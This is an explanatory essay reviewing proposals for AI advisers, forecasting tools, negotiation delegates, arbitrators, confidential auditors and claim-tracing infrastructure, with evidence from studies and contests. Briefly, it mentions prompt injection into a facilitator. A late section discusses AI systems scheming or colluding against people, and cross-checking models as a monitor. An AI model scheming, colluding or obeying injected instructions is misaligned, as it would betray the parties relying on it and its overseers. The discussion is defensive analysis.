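Users' later judgments of what they saw are hard to collect. If a feed shows someone 100 items a day and they are willing to answer three questions about last week's, the system collects far more data on what held their attention than on what they valued. People may also not know what they want from a feed, or may misremember which article helped. Forethought adds that a good system needs plenty of data about long-term preferences, but users may supply it only to a system that is already good. It suggests using the plentiful attention data to predict the scarce ratings, checking the predictions in interviews, and starting with people who dislike social media enough to put up with clumsy questions.

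A feed can also change the taste it is supposed to serve. Someone who has read its selections for a year may approve of them partly because of that exposure, and a delayed rating can't detect this. Forethought also concedes that people can make decisions they endorse that are bad for the world.

The other obstacle is that platforms funded by advertising lose revenue when people watch less. Builders could filter existing feeds, which the platforms may resist, or start new ones. Forethought suggests starting with much smaller projects, such as a recommender for the builder's own friends or a way to make delayed reviews fun.

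*Deep briefing* would give the mayor something like a chief of staff. The system would ask her about the decision and what matters to her, then read the email and documents she lets it see. It would look for precedents, work out who cares about the plant and how much power they have, generate options, and look for weak points in each. The brief would show how confident the system is in each point, and she could expand any part or change an assumption and rerun the analysis.

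Much of what a human adviser knows is never written down, such as that the finance chair will vote against any loan his predecessor proposed. Forethought notes that language models give good standard advice in standard situations but do worse when the details of a case matter more. It suggests starting with briefs for a team's own meetings, or with purchases such as second-hand cars, where many buyers face similar choices but no single answer suits them all.

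A *guardian angel* would run all the time, reading recent messages, documents and calendar entries, on the user's own device where possible. Classifiers would look for common legal, financial, privacy and personal mistakes, and for signs of tiredness or hurry. Depending on how serious the problem looked, the tool would do nothing or show a faint mark, a question or an explicit warning. If the mayor wrote a furious reply to the farmers' union at eleven at night, the angel might offer to hold it until morning.

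False alarms could annoy people even more here than with the rhetoric flags. If the mayor sends 800 emails a month and would regret one, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of the others interrupts her about 16 times for every useful warning. Forethought expects people to tolerate guardian angels only once the tools are very reliable. It suggests starting with a plug-in for heated emails, or with finance firms, where one bad trade can cost enough to justify many interruptions. It also worries that people will find the tool paternalistic, and it warns against "fallen angels", similar tools that manipulate people or restrict their choices. A record of somebody's keystrokes and moods would be very useful to an employer building a tool of that kind.

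The other two advisers are closer to things people already use. *Personalised learning systems* would find out what a user knows, design a curriculum and fit short lessons into the day. *Reflection scaffolding* would be an AI coach that mostly asks questions and refers anyone in a crisis to expert help. Forethought worries that the people who would benefit most from the coach, including leaders with fixed beliefs, are among the least likely to use it.

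### Looking ahead and looking behind the news

A *superforecaster* is someone with an exceptional record of predicting events. In Forethought's sketch of *ambient superforecasting*, anyone could get a forecast of that quality as easily as a search result. For example, a mayor might ask whether a new treatment plant will fix her town's water. The system would turn this into questions with checkable answers, such as whether nitrate at every test point will be below the legal limit in June 2029. For each question, it would find a *reference class* (a set of similar past cases, such as other towns' plants), search for news, and estimate a probability. Finally, it would explain how the precise questions differ from what she meant, for instance that a 90% chance of low nitrate doesn't mean residents will trust the tap water.

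Forethought suggests building this translation step as a separate project. A tool could list all the ways a precise question misses what the user meant. The harder problem is that models often fail to detect when a question is unlike those they handle well, and many of the most important questions are of this kind.

*Scenario planning on tap* would explore what might happen and why. The user describes a situation and a possible action. The system identifies the main actors and simulates events forward in time, with AI models choosing what each actor does and a "game master" model judging the consequences. After hundreds of runs, it reports the common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference.

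These percentages depend on the game master. Suppose a scenario requires five successive events, each with a true chance of 50%, and the game master treats each as 70% likely. The scenario then occurs in about 17% of runs, although its true probability is about 3%, and more runs would not correct the error. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 before 2030, so Forethought suggests testing methods on past situations, using models that have no information about what happened next, or starting with war games whose rules already exist. Some of the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellows had already worked on scenario tools. In a comment on Forethought's forum version, a reader proposed merging scenario planning with forecasting so that forecasts supply the likelihoods. At least for the near-term steps, those forecasts would have a track record, unlike the game master's guesses.

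*Automated OSINT* (open-source intelligence, or analysis of publicly available information) would help explain current events by comparing each news story with its database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. It would then summarise what the story suggests about motives. If an equipment maker praised a stricter water standard, the mayor could click on the story and learn that the company sells the only filter that meets it.

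It is easy to invent a plausible motive, but public information often can't show whether it is the right one, and a confident report could do harm if many people relied on it. People with private information would keep their advantage and might publish selectively to steer the tool. Forethought guesses that the benefits outweigh these risks but isn't sure. Its first projects include a newsletter with a transparent method, and a page that assigns probabilities to two sides' conflicting claims and lets readers enter their own starting assumptions.

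Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users of all three strategic tools at first. If results keep improving with more computing power, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else, so Forethought wants the tools to be widely available.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to measure. A forecaster's overall Brier score is the average of the squared differences on all their questions, as in this invented record:

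| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approves the plant | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| The farmers sue | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The state offers a grant | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The mayor resigns | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Water bills rise by a tenth | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The differences add up to 0.31, so the score is 0.31 ÷ 5 = 0.062. Somebody who always answers 50% scores a much worse 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses as the benchmark for no skill. But somebody who knew only that about one such event in five happens, and answered 20% every time, would score 0.16. A low Brier score may therefore just mean that the questions were easy, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, compares each score with what the base rate alone would earn.

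### Leaked answers

The quick way to test a forecaster is past-casting, more often called *backtesting*, which Finnveden suggested. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak to the model.

Sometimes the choice of test question reveals the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester could not yet have recorded a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' test set had resolved early in this way. They also found that weak classifiers could score over 80% on one set of questions that researchers had generated from later news.

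Search engines also leak information from after a cutoff date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until 2021. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem either, because models can't reliably date their own knowledge, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

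Even a faint leak distorts the score substantially. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give a 40% chance to something that did happen, which scores 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, it becomes 70%, and the score improves to 0.09. That is 75% of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this as a general rule for leaks that pull a forecast toward the truth.

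Zhang and Stadie also showed that the usual check for leaked answers, looking for a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff, doesn't work. Four of five leading models showed a drop even when every question came from after the cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Models know more about recent events, so their forecasts get worse over time even without a leak. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one that couldn't have seen the answers. Otherwise, testers can wait for new events.

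### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, waits for the outcomes before scoring forecasts. It mixes questions from prediction markets with questions that a program generates from databases on subjects such as share prices and conflicts. The institute's early comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model (GPT-4.5) and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. On market questions alone, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported about 0.039 for superforecasters and about 0.059 for the best AI in spring 2026. That gap is roughly the difference between always giving the true outcome a probability of 80% and always giving it 76%.

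In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the start-up Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above them on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores come from one round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. The company also suspects that AI systems copy the markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another worry, that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute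 concedes that its comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these problems. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten bots with the best results on other questions answered the same 99 new questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and let the professionals discuss the questions. It scored each yes-or-no question as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column converts the average score into more familiar terms, as if every question were yes-or-no.

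| Season | Bots' average score | If the professionals put 80% on what happened, the bots put about |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. With 99 questions, the spring result is compatible with anything from 76% to 82% in the last column, so it can't establish that the teams are exactly equal, but it does undercut Good Judgment's claim that the professionals win these contests "by a large margin". Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

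In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. It reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. This difference may matter more to a small town than slightly better accuracy, since the town could never have hired the superforecasters.

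### The questions the mayor would ask

The contests mostly ask whether something will happen within a few months, but the mayor wants to know what will happen if the town builds the plant. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters.

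Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead her. Towns that build treatment plants may have worse water five years later than towns that don't, because their water was worse to begin with. To measure whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

Nobody has tested AI forecasters over decades, and forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists among their failures. Some experts attribute such failures to bad luck on many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies fails in a field changing so fast. This weakness matters because Forethought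 most hopes these tools will help people steer through rapid AI progress.

### What happens to people who take the advice

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant to use while answering six forecasting questions. One assistant followed superforecasters' methods, and another was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both improved people's accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. This is encouraging about AI advice, but less so about people's ability to tell a careful adviser from a careless one.

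The harm appears when the adviser is wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. GPT-4 made them faster and better at tasks it could do. On a business problem that the researchers chose to be beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. A mayor reading a deep brief about an unusual river would be in the same position.

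One remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by asking participants to decide first. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. An adviser that learns from immediate ratings would drop the feature that protects its users. This is good evidence for Forethought's emphasis on later judgement.

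The evidence for AI personal advisers is weaker. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain discuss their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes. About three-quarters later reported following its advice, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than that of a control group. One short conversation is a limited test of a coach meant to be used for years, but the result suggests that people readily follow AI advice whether or not it helps them much.

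People may also lose skills they stop practising. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students AI help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group while practising, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the loss. A personalised learning system would therefore have to withhold answers even when students ask for them.

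Experienced professionals may also lose skill when they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The team compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes in the clinics may explain part of the fall.

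Losing a skill matters less if the tool is always available and better, as with arithmetic and calculators. But Forethought relies on people to sanity-check early briefing tools, and a mayor who hasn't analysed a budget herself for five years will be worse at checking them. She could write down her own view before opening the brief, which would take ten minutes and keep her in practice.

### Whether a chatbot will do

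Forethought acknowledges an objection to its proposed personal advisers, which is that people already ask general chatbots for the same help. It suggests ways that dedicated advisers could do better, such as offering a better interface, training on experts' methods, having easier access to a user's situation and measuring advice by later reflection. It also accepts that dedicated tools may have no advantage, in which case the best plan is to influence the companies that make the chatbots.

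Forecasting offers the best evidence on whether dedicated systems outperform plain models, because both enter the same contests. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that an AI superforecaster is usually a leading general model with scaffolding that guides it through a long research process, which makes it slower and more expensive. The extra research seems to improve results. The best of the single-prompt bots that Metaculus runs placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. After surveying its contestants, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes much more difference when everyone uses the strongest models.

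In November 2026, though, Astral Codex Ten put general models only about six months behind the specialists. Specialist bots also don't take much to build. One man in Texas spent under 150 hours making the bot that won September's Metaculus Cup. A company selling ambient superforecasting to the public would have to keep rebuilding its product to stay ahead of a chatbot its customers already pay for.

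Fantasy football gives a rougher comparison. According to *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026), seven fantasy English Premier League teams that followed chatbots' instructions averaged 499 points early in the 2026–27 season, almost the same as the average player's 502. A purpose-built model had finished in the top 0.5% the season before. The two results come from different seasons and involved very different amounts of expert effort, but they are consistent with the results of the forecasting contests.

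Chatbots already do much of what the sketch describes for briefing, learning and reflection. By the end of 2025, the main ones could search the web, write long reports with sources, remember earlier conversations and, with permission, read a user's email and files. OpenAI had added a study mode that guides students with questions. A developer could still do well with a tool for a narrow trade whose experts supply their methods, but a general briefing tool now offers little that the main chatbots don't.

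The recommender and the guardian angel differ from the other sketches because they have to work inside other companies' feeds, mail programs and phones. A chatbot in a separate window can't stop a user from sending an email. The firms that control those programs could add such features most easily, but platforms funded by advertising have the least reason to.

Chatbots are also still rarely judged by whether users endorse their advice later. Companies see at once whether a user likes an answer, but the experiments on flattery found that people tend to prefer flattering answers. An independent group could ask users a month after a decision whether they would take the same advice again, and publish the results for each chatbot. That would be cheaper than building a rival adviser, and useful no matter who makes the advisers. But it would have few paying customers, because most people will use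 whatever advice is in front of them. A reader of the Forethought sketches likewise pointed out that people who do careful checking for passive users need an income.

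## Sketches for negotiation, arbitration and verified agreements

The town may still fail to agree on its treatment plant because talks take too long, each side hides what it would accept, or nobody trusts the others to keep their promises. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (April 2026) describes six tools for such problems and two ideas that support those tools.

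Forethought also has larger problems in mind, such as the race between AI developers who can't count on one another to slow down.

### Fast facilitation

The first tool would help a group of 3 to 300 people reach a decision without a meeting. An AI system would:

1. read background material on the decision
2. hold a short private conversation with each person
3. map the points of agreement and disagreement, adding its own research where necessary
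4. work out who is most likely to know something that would change the picture
5. write a summary and check it with the people most concerned
6. propose a statement or a next step, and revise it until it has as much support as possible.

The number of rounds would depend on how much the decision matters. A participant might lie to the system, or slip instructions for the AI model into an answer. Forethought thinks letting everyone look for such abuse may be enough. But people speak more freely in private, so the most useful answers may be the hardest to inspect. Forethought also suggests that separate services could confirm a confidential fact without revealing it.

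### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence for this tool comes from a system that Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another. Each person wrote a private opinion, on average 65 words long, and the system then worked like this:

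- One language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
- Another model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
- A program counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
- The members rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes a new set.

Counting rankings instead of adding up scores limits how much people can gain by exaggerating. Suppose four people give draft A 6 points out of 10 and draft B 5, while a fifth gives A 1 and B 10. B has the higher total, 30 to 25, but A wins on rankings, four to one. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues credit the simulated election with most of the system's success.

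To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate, with some training and a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

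Participants preferred the revised statement from the second round to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it simply because they had worked on it, so another 50 groups compared revisions by a machine given their criticisms with revisions by one that wasn't. These groups ranked the revisions informed by their criticisms higher.

Members' positions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions directly. But as with Community Notes, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the design didn't include a check on whether the opinions were based on good information.

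The groups were also far smaller than the 300 people that Forethought has in mind. With a thousand opinions, nobody can easily tell whether the machine made some of them up, and a statement written to please everybody may say very little. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, then finding common ground among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statement at each level. However, a minority view could disappear early. If 100 residents object to the plant and are spread evenly, each table has only one objector and could leave the objection out of its statement.

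Later writers have questioned the goal as well. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who holds that choosing the training data and what to maximise already implies a view of what deliberation is for. Participants' time is another limit. The machine saves the mediator work, but participants still have to read, write and come back, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them.

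### Automated negotiation

Forethought would use such representatives, which it calls delegates, to bargain:

1. Each party tells its delegate what it wants. The delegate reads the relevant documents and asks about anything unclear.
2. The delegates talk through a neutral mediating system run by somebody both sides trust. It can hear secrets without passing them on.
3. The mediator looks for deals that every party would like.
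4. A delegate goes back to its client when something important comes up and it isn't sure what the client would say.
5. The client gets a proposal, with an explanation of what it would take to get more.

A mediator that knows both sides' priorities could find trades that neither side would risk suggesting. For example, if households mainly want clean water by spring and farmers mainly fear a bill after a bad harvest, the households could pay first and the farmers could repay them in good years.

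Forethought admits that nobody can yet make such a system secure enough for high stakes, or ensure that a delegate serves its client's real interests instead of just pleasing the client. It suggests practising on low-stakes questions, such as how to set the office thermostat.

### Why honesty can't always pay

Better technology won't remove every reason to lie to the mediator. Suppose the town wants to buy a farmer's field for the plant. Each side knows what the field is worth to itself, but knows only that its value to the other side is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million.

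If the mediator splits the difference between the two figures, the town gains by understating its value for the field. When the field is worth $800,000 to the town and $400,000 to the farmer, honest reports lead to a price of $600,000. If the town reports $600,000 instead, the price falls to $500,000. The farmer has the same reason to overstate. In the standard solution to this game, a town that values the field at $800,000 offers about $617,000, and a farmer who values it at $600,000 asks for $650,000. They don't trade, although a sale would have created $200,000 of value.

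In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can avoid all such losses if the parties take part voluntarily, nobody adds money from outside, and it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile. The reason is that removing both the losses and the temptation to lie would take outside money. For example, the mediator could charge the town the farmer's figure and pay the farmer the town's figure, so that neither side's report affected its own price. With values of $800,000 and $400,000, the mediator would collect $400,000 and pay out $800,000.

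In the example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, the field is worth more to the town than to the farmer in half of all cases, by an average of 1/3. A perfect mediator would therefore create an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The best procedure without outside money completes a sale only if the town's value is at least 1/4 higher than the farmer's, so its average gain across all cases is only 9/64.

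| Procedure | Cases that end in a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale happens | 50% | 1/6 (about $167,000) |
| Best possible without outside money | 28% | 9/64 (about $141,000) |
| Fixed price of $500,000, take it or leave it | 25% | 1/8 ($125,000) |

The best procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but loses only about 16% of the gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. The fixed price gives nobody a reason to lie and captures three-quarters of the gains.

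A commenter on a forum version, *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, concluded that a mediator might as well make honesty the best strategy and accept the loss. With the right pricing rule, the best procedure does this, but the mediator then has to refuse sales that it knows are worthwhile. If the town and the farmer expect to settle by phone after a refusal, they again have a reason to misstate their figures.

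Forethought hopes for a system in which lying seldom helps, or in which people can't tell when it would. One of the writers suggested in the comments that the theorem assumes perfectly rational players, and that real people may not be able to work out the best lie. This seems a weak hope for a tool that gives every party an AI delegate, because the delegate could work out the best lie for them.

The writers' other suggestions are more promising. Parties who deal with one another repeatedly have a reputation to protect, and bringing in more parties or more issues may leave more room for agreement. Reputation also helps with another reader's worry that a delegate known to be truthful would lose to a person who can still bluff. One of the writers replied that an honest delegate can withhold information, and can earn a reputation for honesty more easily than an individual, whose record is usually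 too short for others to judge.

### Arbitration

If a dispute costs $5,000 to settle, nobody will pursue a builder over a $2,000 leak, and some people won't hire the builder in the first place. Forethought wants parties to be able to write a clause into a contract that sends disputes to a neutral AI arbitrator. The arbitrator would:

1. read the contract when the parties sign it, confirm that they agree with its reading, and point out unclear terms
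2. collect documents, payment records and messages when a dispute arises, and interview both sides
3. consider the case from several viewpoints, such as legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's own view, and simulate a debate where reasonable people would differ
4. explain its decision in detail
5. if the parties have agreed to it, release or withhold money held in a joint account, with a small penalty for evidence that is very probably fake
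6. reconsider the case for a small fee, or bring in human reviewers for a larger one, with the courts as a last resort.

Forethought thinks current models can do basic versions of the first four steps. They struggle with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet prove that an arbitrator is neutral. Courts would also have to recognise the decisions. One suggested first project avoids most of these problems by giving an AI the same papers as a human arbitrator and comparing their decisions, with only the human's decision counting.

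The comparison would miss that a company with a copy of the arbitrator could rehearse a case a thousand times and submit the version that wins most often, which it can't do with a human judge and which a homeowner with one leak wouldn't know how to do. Keeping the model secret would make it harder to rehearse, but also harder for outsiders to check that the model is fair.

### Confidential monitoring and trusted hardware

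Suppose the farmers agree to use less fertiliser. The households want proof, but the farmers don't want neighbours and buyers reading their accounts. In Forethought's sketch of *confidential monitoring*, the two sides hire an AI auditor together and:

1. agree on the questions it will answer, such as whether each farm stayed under the limit
2. give it access to the farms' records, and let it ask for anything that seems to be missing
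3. receive a report with its answers, which also covers whether it got enough data and whether anyone tried to mislead it
4. have the records deleted from its computers.

Both sides have to trust whoever runs the auditor. A *trusted execution environment* would reduce the trust required. It is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The households can compare this fingerprint with that of the program they approved, and check the signature against the chip maker's certificate.

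If the hardware works as intended, the households know which program ran, and the farmers know that its operator couldn't copy their records. Neither group learns whether the program is any good, since an auditor biased towards farmers would still have a valid fingerprint. The chip also can't check whether the records are complete, so a farmer who bought fertiliser for cash would still pass.

The answers can also reveal secrets. If the households could keep asking whether a farm used more than some amount, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the figure to about a thousandth of the possible range, so the parties need to agree on a fixed set of questions beforehand.

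The hardware can also fail. Attackers have inferred secrets from a chip's timing and patterns of memory use. In 2025 academic researchers reported TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000, attached between the processor and its memory, to extract the keys behind the signatures. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the machine. That matters little to a business renting space in a guarded data centre, but it is a serious problem for a treaty under which the inspected country owns the computers. One project Forethought proposes would find out whether two parties can establish exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them.

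One reader asked what would stop a party from feeding the auditor easily produced, AI-generated evidence. A writer of the sketches called this the main reason monitoring is the hardest of the six tools. He thought the auditor would eventually need to explore for itself, perhaps with cameras and robots, since it is much harder to fake a whole world than a set of documents. The reader replied that cameras can't show whether somebody meant to keep a promise. The writer agreed that such cases are difficult and said the tool was mainly for agreements about things that are easier to observe. In the case of the farms, the households would probably learn more from testing the river than from reading the accounts.

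### Matchmaking, oversight and rules

*Background networking* would find people who ought to meet. With permission, a system would use a person's messages and posts to build a private profile of what they want, search other people's profiles, and tell both sides about a promising match. Profiles that are too open would help stalkers and police states, while completely private ones would help criminals find partners. Forethought has no solution, but expects companies to build such tools anyway, with less care.

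*Structured transparency for democratic oversight* proposes AI systems that would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records in a sealed environment and report only the mismatches. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The simplest version would help inspectors who already have legal access to the documents, and builders could test it on old cases such as the Enron emails. A version with continuous access would probably need new laws, which the institutions might resist. Because the system could make false accusations, an accused department would need a chance to supply more data.

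The two supporting ideas are useful for several of these tools. To represent someone, an AI delegate has to learn what they want, either by interviewing them or by studying their writing. A person might have different delegates for different jobs. *Charter tech* would analyse rules such as constitutions and voting procedures, predict how people would exploit them, and suggest safer wording. A would-be autocrat could use the same analysis to find loopholes, so Forethought wants everyone to have it. It suggests starting with groups that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects.

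### Cartels and coups

Forethought warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals work together, or a small group plan a coup. It also worries that people will become more selfish if automatic enforcement replaces the social ties that encourage decent behaviour.

Price-fixing shows how this could happen. Cartels can't take a cheating member to court, so they often break down when members secretly undercut one another. In an invented example, each member earns 10 a month while the cartel holds, a secret cheat earns 18 a month until the others notice, and everyone earns 4 a month after that. Over two years, a loyal member earns 240 if the cartel holds. A cheat who goes unnoticed for the first year earns more, 12 × 18 + 12 × 4 = 264. If a confidential monitor exposes him after a month, he earns 18 + 23 × 4 = 110.

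A private system of enforcement may be worth more to people who can't use courts and auditors than to law-abiding businesses, which already have them. That would be awkward for a programme meant to help society more than its enemies. However, cheap facilitation and matchmaking could help millions of consumers or voters more than small cliques, which already find it fairly easy to organise.

The phrase "defense-favoured" is meant to exclude speeding up all coordination tools indiscriminately. Forethought wants careful projects in well-chosen areas, but says it isn't confident which areas are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis. It is most comfortable with facilitation that everyone can observe and with charter tools that are widely available. The label therefore doesn't yet give funders a test to apply. A rough test might be whether outsiders who would be harmed by an agreement can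 find out that it exists. That would rule out a secret pact between rival companies but allow a town meeting run by an AI. It could also allow confidential monitoring of an arms treaty, if the treaty is public and only the evidence is secret.

Forethought gives two reasons for building these tools despite the danger. The benefits could be very large, and somebody will almost certainly build them, so people who worry about misuse should influence the early versions. The second reason is a stronger argument for working on safeguards than for building the tools sooner.

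### The AI as a point of attack

Readers also raised dangers that don't come from the tools' users. One observed that if AI systems negotiate for people, settle their disputes, audit their promises and know their wishes, anyone who could manipulate those systems would have great power, and so would the systems themselves if they had their own aims. A writer of the sketches agreed that this was a serious concern, but was currently more worried about people tampering with the systems than about the systems scheming. He thought many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than those of spring 2026, and that effective scheming would take considerably more ability.

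He suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the main one and investigating whenever their outputs differ. This would catch a newer model that had started to favour one side, as long as the older ones didn't share the fault. A commenter on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* worried that if every negotiating tool ran on Claude, any kind of conflict that Claude handles badly would go badly everywhere, and any favouritism would affect every deal. Checking with models from several developers would help more than checking with old versions of the same one, though models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

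Another reader thought the tools might give AI systems more opportunities to cooperate against people, especially if a capable system with bad aims could win over simpler, obedient ones. The reader compared this to nuclear weapons, where it is probably good that the computers are primitive.

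## The Future of Life Foundation's epistemic stack

A mediator or auditor can't help the town much if farmers and households trust different articles about the wells and nobody can see where either article got its figures. Ben Goldhaber and Oly Sourbut, then both at the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), want shared infrastructure that lets anyone trace a claim back to its evidence. They call it a *full epistemic stack*, after the software term for programs arranged in layers, each using the one below.

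Sourbut posted the essay on 19 December 2025. Six days later, Forethought published a sketch of much the same idea under the name *provenance tracing*. Forethought concentrates on the mechanisms for tracing a claim, while Goldhaber and Sourbut say more about how different groups could build different parts.

### The layers

| Layer | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Articles, data, recordings, posts | The same items, with a record of who made them and how |
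| Structure: inference | Those items | A map from each claim to the evidence offered for it |
| Structure: discourse | Claims, and what people have said in reply | The competing positions, the best case for each and the biggest gaps |
| Assessment | Both maps, a reader's question, and that reader's views about whom to trust | A summary or judgement for that reader |

Applications such as context notes, encyclopaedias and chatbots would sit on top. Goldhaber and Sourbut don't expect many people to use the lower layers directly.

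Ingestion matters because most knowledge is second-hand. Few people can check Hawaii's climate themselves, and for most purposes they can take someone's word for it. When more is at stake, they may want a source with a reputation to lose, or a cryptographic signature showing which device made a recording. When a reader asked about deepfaked videos, the answer was that proving important recordings genuine looks more feasible than spotting every fake.

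The inference layer would make citations easier to check. A footnote often cites a whole book in support of one sentence, so a reader who wants to check it has to find the passage. A language model can do that search, and if it saves the result in a common format, the next reader doesn't have to repeat it. The discourse layer would record objections and replies as well. Nothing would be deleted from it, so an interested party who denies a claim or smears its supporters only adds another entry. Goldhaber and Sourbut concede that summaries of the record can reintroduce bias, and hardly anyone would read it without a summary.

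Goldhaber and Sourbut also want to leave judgements of trust to the applications. The shared layers would hold as few opinions as possible, and each application would weigh the evidence in its own way. Forethought's version would calculate reliability scores as part of the infrastructure, though Forethought considers letting users adjust them. People who disagree about whom to trust could share Goldhaber and Sourbut's maps more easily than Forethought's. But readers in a hurry want a verdict, so whoever supplies the most popular application would have much of the power that the design is meant to spread around.

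### Tracing one statistic

Suppose an article contains this sentence: "Experts confirm that the data centre, which uses 30% of the county's water, has poisoned the town's wells." Forethought's system would first split it into three claims: that the centre uses 30% of the county's water, that it poisoned the wells, and that experts have confirmed this. It would tag each claim with its context, whether it originated in the article or came from elsewhere, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.

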